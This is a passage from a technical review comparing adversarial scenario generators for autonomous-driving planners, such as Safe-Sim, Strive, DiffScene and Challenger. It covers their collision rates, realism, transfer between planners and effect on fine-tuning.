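Cui and colleagues compared SaFeR with ReGentS, the gradient-based attack that alters recorded scenes, and with two other generative attacks, Safe-Sim and Adv-BMT. On Waymo data, the attacker's speed divergence was 0.161 for SaFeR, 0.197 for Safe-Sim, 0.251 for Adv-BMT and 0.259 for ReGentS. The acceleration scores followed the same order, from 0.499 to 0.614. Cui and colleagues averaged each result over ten runs but don't report how much the runs varied.

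Adv-BMT therefore had almost no advantage over ReGentS, the optimised attack, even though Adv-BMT uses a learned traffic model. A reactive planner also avoided collisions much less often in Adv-BMT's scenarios (32.4 per cent) than in ReGentS's (51.0 per cent).

Li and colleagues tested Strive, Safe-Sim and their own CCFM on nuScenes, again with Strive's rule-based planner. Strive's realism distance was 0.83, close to the 0.85 that Chang and colleagues had reported in the Safe-Sim paper. Safe-Sim's was 0.63, much worse than the 0.38 in that paper, so its lead over Strive was less than half as large.

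The length of the simulation may explain part of that change. When Li and colleagues ran Safe-Sim for 20 seconds instead of eight, its realism distance improved to 0.45. The longer run provides more ordinary driving from which to collect statistics, and the attack perhaps takes up a smaller share of it. Two papers that use the same formula, dataset and planner can therefore get different scores if their simulations differ in length.

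CCFM caused the most crashes, in 46.4 per cent of scenes, but its realism distance of 0.78 was only slightly better than Strive's. Its attacker left the road in 10.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.7 per cent for Safe-Sim and 11.2 per cent for Strive. Li and colleagues consider it acceptable that CCFM is less realistic than Safe-Sim, given its higher collision rate.

Kim and Choi report that COSTER, which first constructs a collision snapshot, produces more plausible and varied scenarios than existing attacks. They criticise Strive and CAT for overly aggressive paths that leave the drivable area, and blame simple objectives such as minimising the distance to the ego vehicle. Because this criticism concerns the objective, it applies equally to diffusion attacks that use a distance cost, including Safe-Sim, and is not a reason to prefer sampling to searching.

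COSTER's most detailed comparison is with Adv-BMT, which is also generative. When the two models reconstructed the earlier motion of real vehicles, COSTER's best sample was 0.26 metres from the recorded path on average, and Adv-BMT's was 0.42 metres away. This is good evidence that COSTER reconstructs that motion better than Adv-BMT, but it doesn't show how either compares with optimised attacks.

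### The results side by side

Each row of the table below names the attacks compared in one test and lists their results in the same order. For the realism measures, lower is better. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the scenes, formulas and attack versions differed between tests.

| Test | Target planner | Loop | Collision rate | Realism measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser, nuScenes | Rule-based | Closed | AdvSim 18.5%, Strive 10.3%, AdvDiffuser 11.0% | Divergence × 100: 3.48, 2.64, 2.49 |
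| DiffScene, CARLA junction crossing | Three reinforcement-learning programs | Open (fixed attack path) | Strive 72%, DiffScene 85% | Attacker's acceleration distance: 0.95, 0.37 |
| Safe-Sim, nuScenes | Rule-based | Closed | Strive 36.4%, Safe-Sim 43.2% | Acceleration and jerk distance: 0.85, 0.38 |
| LD-Scene, nuScenes | Rule-based | Closed | AdvSim 24.7%, Strive 22.7%, LD-Scene 40.8% | Attacker off the road: 15.6%, 18.9%, 12.5% |
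| Adv-BMT, Waymo | Recorded path | Open | Strive 53.4%, Adv-BMT 100% | Attacker's speed divergence: 0.117, 0.142 |
| SaFeR, Waymo | Recorded path | Open | ReGentS 73.3%, Safe-Sim 61.6%, Adv-BMT 91.5%, SaFeR 76.1% | Attacker's speed divergence: 0.259, 0.197, 0.251, 0.161 |
| CCFM, nuScenes | Rule-based | Closed | Strive 20.8%, Safe-Sim 25.8%, CCFM 46.4% | Acceleration and jerk distance: 0.83, 0.63, 0.78 |

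Strive's results are a good reason not to rank attacks across rows. Its collision rate ranged from 10.3 to 36.4 per cent in the four closed-loop tests on nuScenes, all with rule-based planners. That spread of about 26 percentage points is wider than the gap between Strive and the newly proposed generative attack in any of the four tests.

### How much the learned traffic model contributes

AdvSim uses neither a learned traffic model nor sampling, while Strive uses a learned model but no sampling. In AdvDiffuser's test, the divergence fell by 0.84 from AdvSim to Strive and by 0.15 from Strive to AdvDiffuser. If these figures are taken at face value, about 85 per cent of the improvement came from searching within a learned model.

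That calculation probably overstates the learned model's contribution. AdvSim caused almost twice as many crashes as Strive, and stronger attacks tend to look less natural. AdvSim also controlled vehicles individually, whereas Strive coordinated them, which Xie and colleagues consider an important reason for Strive's more realistic traffic.

AdvSim and Strive caused crashes about equally often in LD-Scene's test, which makes the comparison fairer. AdvSim's attacker left the road less often than Strive's, and the other traffic was about equally orderly. So using a learned model, as Strive does, doesn't guarantee a more sensible attacker, perhaps because Strive largely switches off its realism penalty for the attacking car.

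The quality of the learned model also matters. When Cui and colleagues replaced the attention mechanism in SaFeR's traffic model with a simpler one, while keeping the same method of choosing the attacker's moves, the attacker's speed divergence rose from 0.161 to 0.205. SaFeR then no longer did better than Safe-Sim on this measure.

Sampling an attack from a trained model doesn't make it more realistic than one found by search if the model or the guidance is poor. Li and colleagues' flow-matching model had a realism distance of 0.77 before they added any attack, already worse than Safe-Sim's 0.63 during an attack. Adding guidance in the style of Safe-Sim increased the distance to 0.92. The resulting attack was less realistic than Strive's and caused only half as many collisions.

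The evidence for sampling itself comes mainly from LD-Scene. With the same decoder as Strive, it caused more crashes and kept its attacker on the road more often, but it also produced more collisions among bystanders. A better-controlled experiment would give both methods the same starting scene, objective and computing time, and keep the best of ten attempts from each. Any remaining difference would be much easier to attribute to sampling.

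### Attacks of different strength

Most of these comparisons use one setting for each attack, although nearly every attack's strength can be adjusted. In tests by Chang and colleagues, giving more weight to Safe-Sim's time-to-collision cost led to more crashes but slightly less realistic traffic. A tester could therefore reverse a close result by choosing a gentle setting for one method and a strong one for another. Running each attack at several strengths and comparing realism at equal collision rates would avoid this.

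Some comparisons are more informative because one attack both caused more crashes and was more realistic. Safe-Sim beat Strive on both measures, so a difference in attack strength is unlikely to explain its lead. The same is true of CCFM against Strive, though CCFM was only slightly more realistic. When AdvDiffuser is compared with AdvSim, or Adv-BMT with Strive, each attack leads on one measure, so neither is clearly better.

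It also matters who ran the test, because researchers who propose a new attack have usually spent months tuning it and may run older ones with default settings or reimplement them. Comparisons between two older attacks are less prone to this bias. Li and colleagues, who had no attack of their own in the comparison, still found that Safe-Sim did better than Strive on both collisions and realism.

Cui and colleagues compared Safe-Sim, a diffusion attack, with ReGentS, an optimised one. On nuPlan data, Safe-Sim hit a replayed ego vehicle in 74.9 per cent of scenarios and ReGentS in 61.7 per cent, and Safe-Sim's attacker had more realistic speeds and accelerations. On Waymo data, Safe-Sim's motion was again more realistic, but it caused fewer crashes than ReGentS. These results are the best reasons to think that a well-made diffusion attack can be more realistic than an optimised one. However,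 Adv-BMT nearly tied with ReGentS in the same test, so the conclusion may not apply to every generative attack.

Hardly any of these tests measured whether the crashes were avoidable. Strive has a separate step that discards unavoidable crashes, but none of the six tests that include it compares the attacks on avoidability. Cui and colleagues did compare attacks this way, but without Strive. On nuPlan, a reactive planner solved 61.5 per cent of Safe-Sim's scenarios and 53.4 per cent of ReGentS's, even though Safe-Sim's attacks hit the replayed ego vehicle more often. The planner solved 80.1 per cent of the scenarios from SaFeR, which explicitly looks for moves that leave an escape.

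## Whether scenarios transfer to other planners and make them safer

A collision rate describes one attack against one planner, but a developer needs scenarios that stay useful after the software changes, and a regulator may want one set for planners from several companies. Many attacks generate their scenarios against a surrogate planner because the real one is slow or gives no access to its internals. Such a scenario may expose a weakness that only the surrogate has. For example, AdvSim's scenarios lost their effect when Wang and colleagues tested them on a stronger planner.

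Developers also want to train planners on these scenarios. Training against an attack may teach a planner to handle danger in general, but it may also teach it to brake whenever another car comes near.

### AdvDiffuser's transfer test

Xie and colleagues prepared each attack using one planner and then ran it against another. They used their rule-based planner and two neural networks that imitate recorded traffic, SimNet and TrafficSim. The table gives the rule-based planner's collision rate under attacks prepared with each planner.

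| Attack | Prepared on the rule-based planner | Prepared on SimNet | Prepared on TrafficSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 18.54% | 16.20% | 15.96% |
| Strive | 10.33% | 9.56% | 10.03% |
| Adv-RL | 10.56% | 10.74% | 9.62% |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03% | 11.03% | 11.50% |

AdvDiffuser caused exactly as many collisions after preparation on SimNet as after direct preparation, while AdvSim caused 13 per cent fewer. Xie and colleagues present this stability as AdvDiffuser's advantage. But AdvSim still caused more collisions after transfer than AdvDiffuser did in either case. Compared with log replay, the transferred AdvSim raised the collision rate by 7.75 percentage points and AdvDiffuser by 2.58. AdvDiffuser's effect was small even with direct preparation, which left little room for it to fall.

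The drops are also small. With about 426 scenes, AdvSim lost ten crashes and Strive about three. Either could be chance.

Attacks transferred better between similar planners. TrafficSim crashed in 31.69 per cent of scenes when AdvSim used SimNet, the other neural network, as its surrogate, but in 20.89 per cent when it used the rule-based planner. Xie and colleagues suggest that an attack works best when it predicts the target planner accurately, which is easier when the surrogate has a similar structure. They therefore consider the rule-based planner the most informative target. Testers should be wary of transfer results when the surrogate and target are similar, and even more so when one model is both planner and attacker, as in the design by Pal and colleagues.

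AdvDiffuser can also adapt to a new planner during a short warm-up that updates only its small reward model. Collision rates rose for every new planner within 90 steps of interaction. This helps a developer who can run the planner under test, but not a regulator who wants to fix one set of scenarios in advance. The warm-up also makes the attack specific to that planner again, so a collision rate measured afterward isn't evidence of transfer.

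### DiffScene's surrogate and its training test

Xu and colleagues generated DiffScene's scenarios against a surrogate they had trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning method. They then tested the scenarios on three other driving programs, trained with SAC, PPO and TD3. The SAC target differed from the surrogate only in its random starting weights.

At junction crossings, DiffScene's collision rate had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across the three programs. AT, the optimisation-based attack with hand-written constraints, averaged 62 per cent with a standard deviation of 49 points. It worked very well on some programs and hardly at all on another, which Xu and colleagues identify as PPO. In the red-light scenarios, Strive varied slightly less than DiffScene. All three targets were reinforcement-learning programs, so the test doesn't show that DiffScene's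 scenarios would work against a rule-based planner or one that uses camera images.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether training on the scenarios made a driver safer. For each attack, they fine-tuned the SAC driver for 500 episodes on 80 per cent of its junction-crossing scenarios, and repeated this with three random seeds. They pooled the remaining 20 per cent from all the attacks into one test set.

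| Source of the training scenarios | Collision rate | Share of route not completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Adversarial reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Strive | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| AdvSim | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| CARLA's scenario generator | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| AT | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Learning-to-collide | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| DiffScene | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The mixed test set is useful because a driver that had learned to handle only the attack it was trained on would do badly on it. Seven attacks contributed equally, so about a seventh of the test scenarios came from the training attack. But if the split used the 100 scenarios per attack that the paper describes elsewhere, the test set had 140 scenarios, and DiffScene and AT differ by about ten of them. Those 100 scenarios also came from only ten routes, so the driver had probably seen the test routes during training.

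Scenarios from a search with hand-written constraints were therefore nearly as useful for training as those from a diffusion model. Strive's poor result is harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues may have adapted the method incorrectly.

Xu and colleagues calculated average collision rates only from results in which the driver completed more than 70 per cent of its route. This avoids counting a car as safe merely because it barely moved. But it also hides how often fine-tuning produced such a car, and it may have removed some crashes early in the route.

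In most rows, the share of the route not completed is about 0.4 times the collision rate, as expected if crashes were the main reason for stopping. For Learning-to-collide, an older attack that samples scenarios from a probability model, the two numbers are equal. The driver trained on its scenarios probably often stopped without crashing, so its collision rate of 0.32 makes it look better than it was.

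### Turning an adversarial path into video

End-to-end planners work from camera images, so a tester who attacks one has to show it the adversarial vehicle. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, a different group from the DiffScene researchers, generate the path first and the video afterwards:

1. Challenger takes a nuScenes scene and picks a background vehicle at random. A diffusion model trained on nuPlan proposes a batch of paths for it.
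2. A controller drives a simulated vehicle along each path using a bicycle model, which replaces any undrivable path with the nearest motion that the controller can achieve.
3. A score penalises leaving the road, hitting anything and staying far from the ego vehicle. Collisions have a weight of 10, road violations 5 and distance 1.
4. Challenger resamples the batch in favour of paths with low penalties. A path whose penalty is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be copied. It then adds noise to the copies, denoises them and scores them again, for five rounds in all.
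5. Once the motion for the whole scene is fixed, a second diffusion model, MagicDriveDiT, renders it as video from six cameras.

A typical scene took 819 seconds, and rendering took almost half of that even with four graphics processors. Rendering every candidate path would have taken far too long.

Unlike most attacks, Challenger avoids a collision with the ego vehicle's recorded path, because its renderer was trained only on scenes without crashes and couldn't render a crash convincingly, and because a forced crash might leave the planner no way to avoid it. Challenger discards any scene in which the recorded path is no longer safe, so a planner can always pass the test by driving as the human did, without reacting to the attacker.

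Four end-to-end planners collided in 1.0 to 7.1 per cent of samples, about 7 to 19 times their rates on ordinary scenes re-rendered by the same model. This comparison matters because the artificial images alone could cause some of the crashes.

To test transfer, Xu, Li and colleagues kept only the scenes in which one planner had failed and ran the other three on them. Those planners failed in 44.7 to 85.1 per cent of the scenes. These rates are high partly because a scene counted as a failure if any of its roughly 39 samples led to a collision. SparseDrive collided in 2.43 per cent of samples at the three-second mark. If samples were independent, it would fail in about 62 per cent of scenes without any selection. The true figure is lower because samples from one scene aren't independent, but the paper doesn't report it, so we can't tell how much selecting scenes raised the failure rates.

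Realistic images can also show unrealistic driving. *RiskStage*, which generates its own adversarial videos, reports that 41.9 per cent of Challenger's attacking vehicles had a peak acceleration above 9.43 metres per second squared, a limit taken from published braking tests, compared with 3.3 per cent of its own.

### Scenes aimed at one camera-based planner

Challenger's score doesn't depend on the planner under test. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, instead built each scene around one planner's weaknesses. They used NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that reconstructs nuScenes streets and sends a vehicle onto a collision course. A planner called DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle before 95.9 per cent of its collisions. The fault was therefore mainly in planning, and the attack could work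 with vehicle positions instead of images.

This avoids a large cost. Rendering one scene took about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and a single attack might need sixty attempts. Seyam and colleagues copied the part of the planner that chooses the path, froze it, and replaced the camera network with a small adapter:

$$\hat\pi(b) = f_{head}\big(A_\theta(b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_f\,\|A_\theta(b)-c\|^2 + \lambda_t\,\|\hat\pi(b)-\tau\|^2$$

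Here $b$ describes the scene from above (vehicles, lanes and the ego vehicle's state), $A_\theta$ is the adapter and $f_{head}$ is the copied planning part. Distillation trains the adapter's output to match the features $c$ that the real camera network produced for the same scene, and the surrogate's path $\hat\pi(b)$ to match the real planner's path $\tau$. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the full planner, and every step is differentiable.

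The attack then adjusts the adversarial vehicle's acceleration and steering through a bicycle model, much as KING does, but with gradients that include the planner's response. The search keeps attacks with different timings and approach angles to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly. For each attack, a separate search looks for an escape that begins after a one-second delay and clears the attacker by at least 4 metres. Seyam and colleagues rejected the 15 per cent of attacks that had no such escape. For each planner, they rendered 50 of the remaining attacks and mixed them with ordinary recordings for fine-tuning, using the escapes as the correct answers.

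Even this surrogate was imperfect. When Seyam and colleagues showed the rendered scenes to the real planners before fine-tuning, SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. The remaining attacks exposed a weakness in the surrogate that the real planners, which worked from rendered images, didn't have.

The table shows closed-loop collision rates on NeuroNCAP after fine-tuning on 50 scenes from each source.

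| Training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Ordinary traffic, with the ego vehicle recovering from errors | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted threats | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Challenger's method | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Each of the two planners did best with scenes designed to attack it. The adversarial scenes from Challenger's method, which are not designed to attack a particular planner, left DiffusionDrive at 38.8 per cent, no better than before.

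That last comparison isn't a fair test of aiming alone, because the Challenger scenes used the recorded human path as the correct answer. Training on them therefore taught the planner to drive as if the attacker weren't there. Xu, Li and colleagues also say that their videos are not meant for training planners for deployment.

The scripted threats allow a cleaner comparison. When Seyam and colleagues relabelled them with the same kind of escape path as their own scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell to 30.8 per cent. This leaves a gap of 11.6 percentage points that better labels can't explain. DiffusionDrive reached the same 30.8 per cent with attacks aimed at SparseDrive, so another planner's attacks helped it no more than the relabelled scripted threats did.

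When each planner trained on scenes generated to attack the other, SparseDrive kept 12.3 of its 15.8 points of improvement, while DiffusionDrive kept only 6.7 of 18.3. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, but those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking ahead.

### Can scenarios be independent of the planner?

AdvDiffuser and DiffScene both treat transfer as an advantage. It is one for a common test, because planners can be ranked only if they all face the same scenarios. But Seyam and colleagues' results suggest that a common set will miss many of the failures that matter most for repairing a particular planner. They tested only two planners on one benchmark, though, and for SparseDrive, using another planner's scenes was just modestly worse than using its own.

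Training on scenes that don't target a specific planner can still make planners safer. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) inserts vehicles on collision courses into reconstructed nuScenes scenes and pairs each with an avoidance path. After SparseDrive was trained on 100 of these scenes, its collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent. The rate for UniAD, another end-to-end planner, fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent, and its frontal and side collisions became slightly more frequent.

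Comparing such studies is risky because their starting figures can differ widely. Theocharous and colleagues measured 52.7 per cent for the original SparseDrive, while Seyam and colleagues measured 28.0 per cent on the same benchmark, a difference as large as the improvement from training. Theocharous and colleagues also chose the version of SparseDrive from the second of five training rounds because it had the best closed-loop performance. If they judged this on NeuroNCAP itself, the 28.2 per cent somewhat overstates the improvement.

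A tester could sensibly keep a fixed set of scenarios for comparing planners and generate a separate, targeted set for repairing each one. Collision rates from the targeted sets shouldn't be used to rank planners, because each planner is tested on different scenarios.

These results don't show whether the attacks should be generative. Seyam and colleagues found their attacks by optimisation and used a generative model only to create the video. A diffusion attack could use the same kind of surrogate, a distilled copy of the planner. In Safe-Sim, for example, such a copy would probably predict the ego vehicle's path better than the general traffic model does.

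### Testing on attacks that training didn't include

After training on one generator's attacks, a planner should be tested on held-out scenes from that generator and on attacks from others. *RiskStage* includes such a test. After UniAD was fine-tuned entirely on the adversarial version of the dataset, its collision rate fell from 19.28 to 16.94 per cent on RiskStage's own test scenes and from 12.68 to 11.31 per cent on Challenger's. On scenes from a third generator, SafeMVDrive, UniAD's rate barely changed, from 21.33 to 21.25 per cent, while DiffusionDrive's fell from 44.18 to 40.23 per cent. The SafeMVDrive set has only 31 scenes.

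The baseline for these comparisons was a planner fine-tuned for just as long on ordinary scenes from the same renderer. Without this baseline, a tester could mistake the effect of extra training, or of adapting to rendered images, for a benefit of the attacks.

The trained planner also has to be tested in closed loop, because open-loop gains don't always carry over. Training on Challenger's scenes cut DiffusionDrive's open-loop collision rate on Challenger's own test from 1.67 to 0.63 per cent, the best result of any training set in Seyam and colleagues' study, but didn't improve its closed-loop collision rate on NeuroNCAP. UniAD showed the same pattern in *CriticalScenes*. Its average distance from the avoidance path three seconds ahead fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres, but it crashed almost as often as before in closed loop, where its own decisions moved the car.

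### Ordinary driving and excessive caution

Too much adversarial training can make planners worse at ordinary driving. *RiskStage* varied the share of training samples from the adversarial dataset and scored three planners in closed loop on ten reconstructed nuScenes scenes. The score combines route completion with safety and comfort, and higher is better.

| Adversarial share | UniAD | VAD | DiffusionDrive |
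|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.331 | 0.185 | 0.297 |
| 25% | 0.413 | 0.221 | 0.306 |
| 50% | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.348 |
| 75% | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.295 |
| 100% | 0.304 | 0.214 | 0.295 |

All three planners did best with a share of 25 or 50 per cent. At 100 per cent, UniAD passed fewer collision checks than the control (0.574 against 0.749) and drove less comfortably, even though its open-loop collision rate on adversarial scenes was at its lowest. Ten scenes and one random seed are too few to determine the ideal share, but the results show that an open-loop score can improve while closed-loop driving gets worse.

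Excessive caution is the hardest fault to detect from collision rates, because stopping prevents most crashes. When Seyam and colleagues replaced the escape paths for the scripted threats with full braking in every case, DiffusionDrive's closed-loop collision rate was 33.1 per cent, close to the 30.8 per cent with proper escapes. They explain that stopping is usually enough when there is one attacker and no cross traffic. A planner that had learned only to brake could therefore do fairly well on such a benchmark.

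SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive don't seem to have become overly cautious in ordinary traffic. On normal nuScenes scenes, the average distance between the planned path and the human's rose by only 0.06 metres for SparseDrive and by less than 0.01 metres for DiffusionDrive. It would have risen much more if either planner had started driving very slowly. But this is an open-loop check, so it can't show whether either planner now slows unnecessarily when a harmless car comes close.

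Training on unavoidable attacks is one likely cause of overly cautious driving, since *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) argues that these attacks give a driving policy no useful signal about how to avoid an accident. This is another reason to remove them before training, even if a few would do little harm in a test.

The problem can show up in speed and route completion. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* trains driving agents against different attacks, then compares them in normal replayed traffic. The agent trained with CAT averaged a speed of 7.21 and completed 67 per cent of its route, compared with 9.27 and 77 per cent for the agent trained with the paper's own method. The CAT agent's collision rate was no lower (0.18 against 0.16), so driving more slowly did not make it measurably safer.

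A more direct check would be to repeat each attack without the dangerous part. In the cut-in example, the other car would approach in the next lane exactly as before but stay there. A well-trained planner should continue at nearly its normal speed. If a planner brakes hard every time, it has learned to brake in response to the approach instead of the cut-in.
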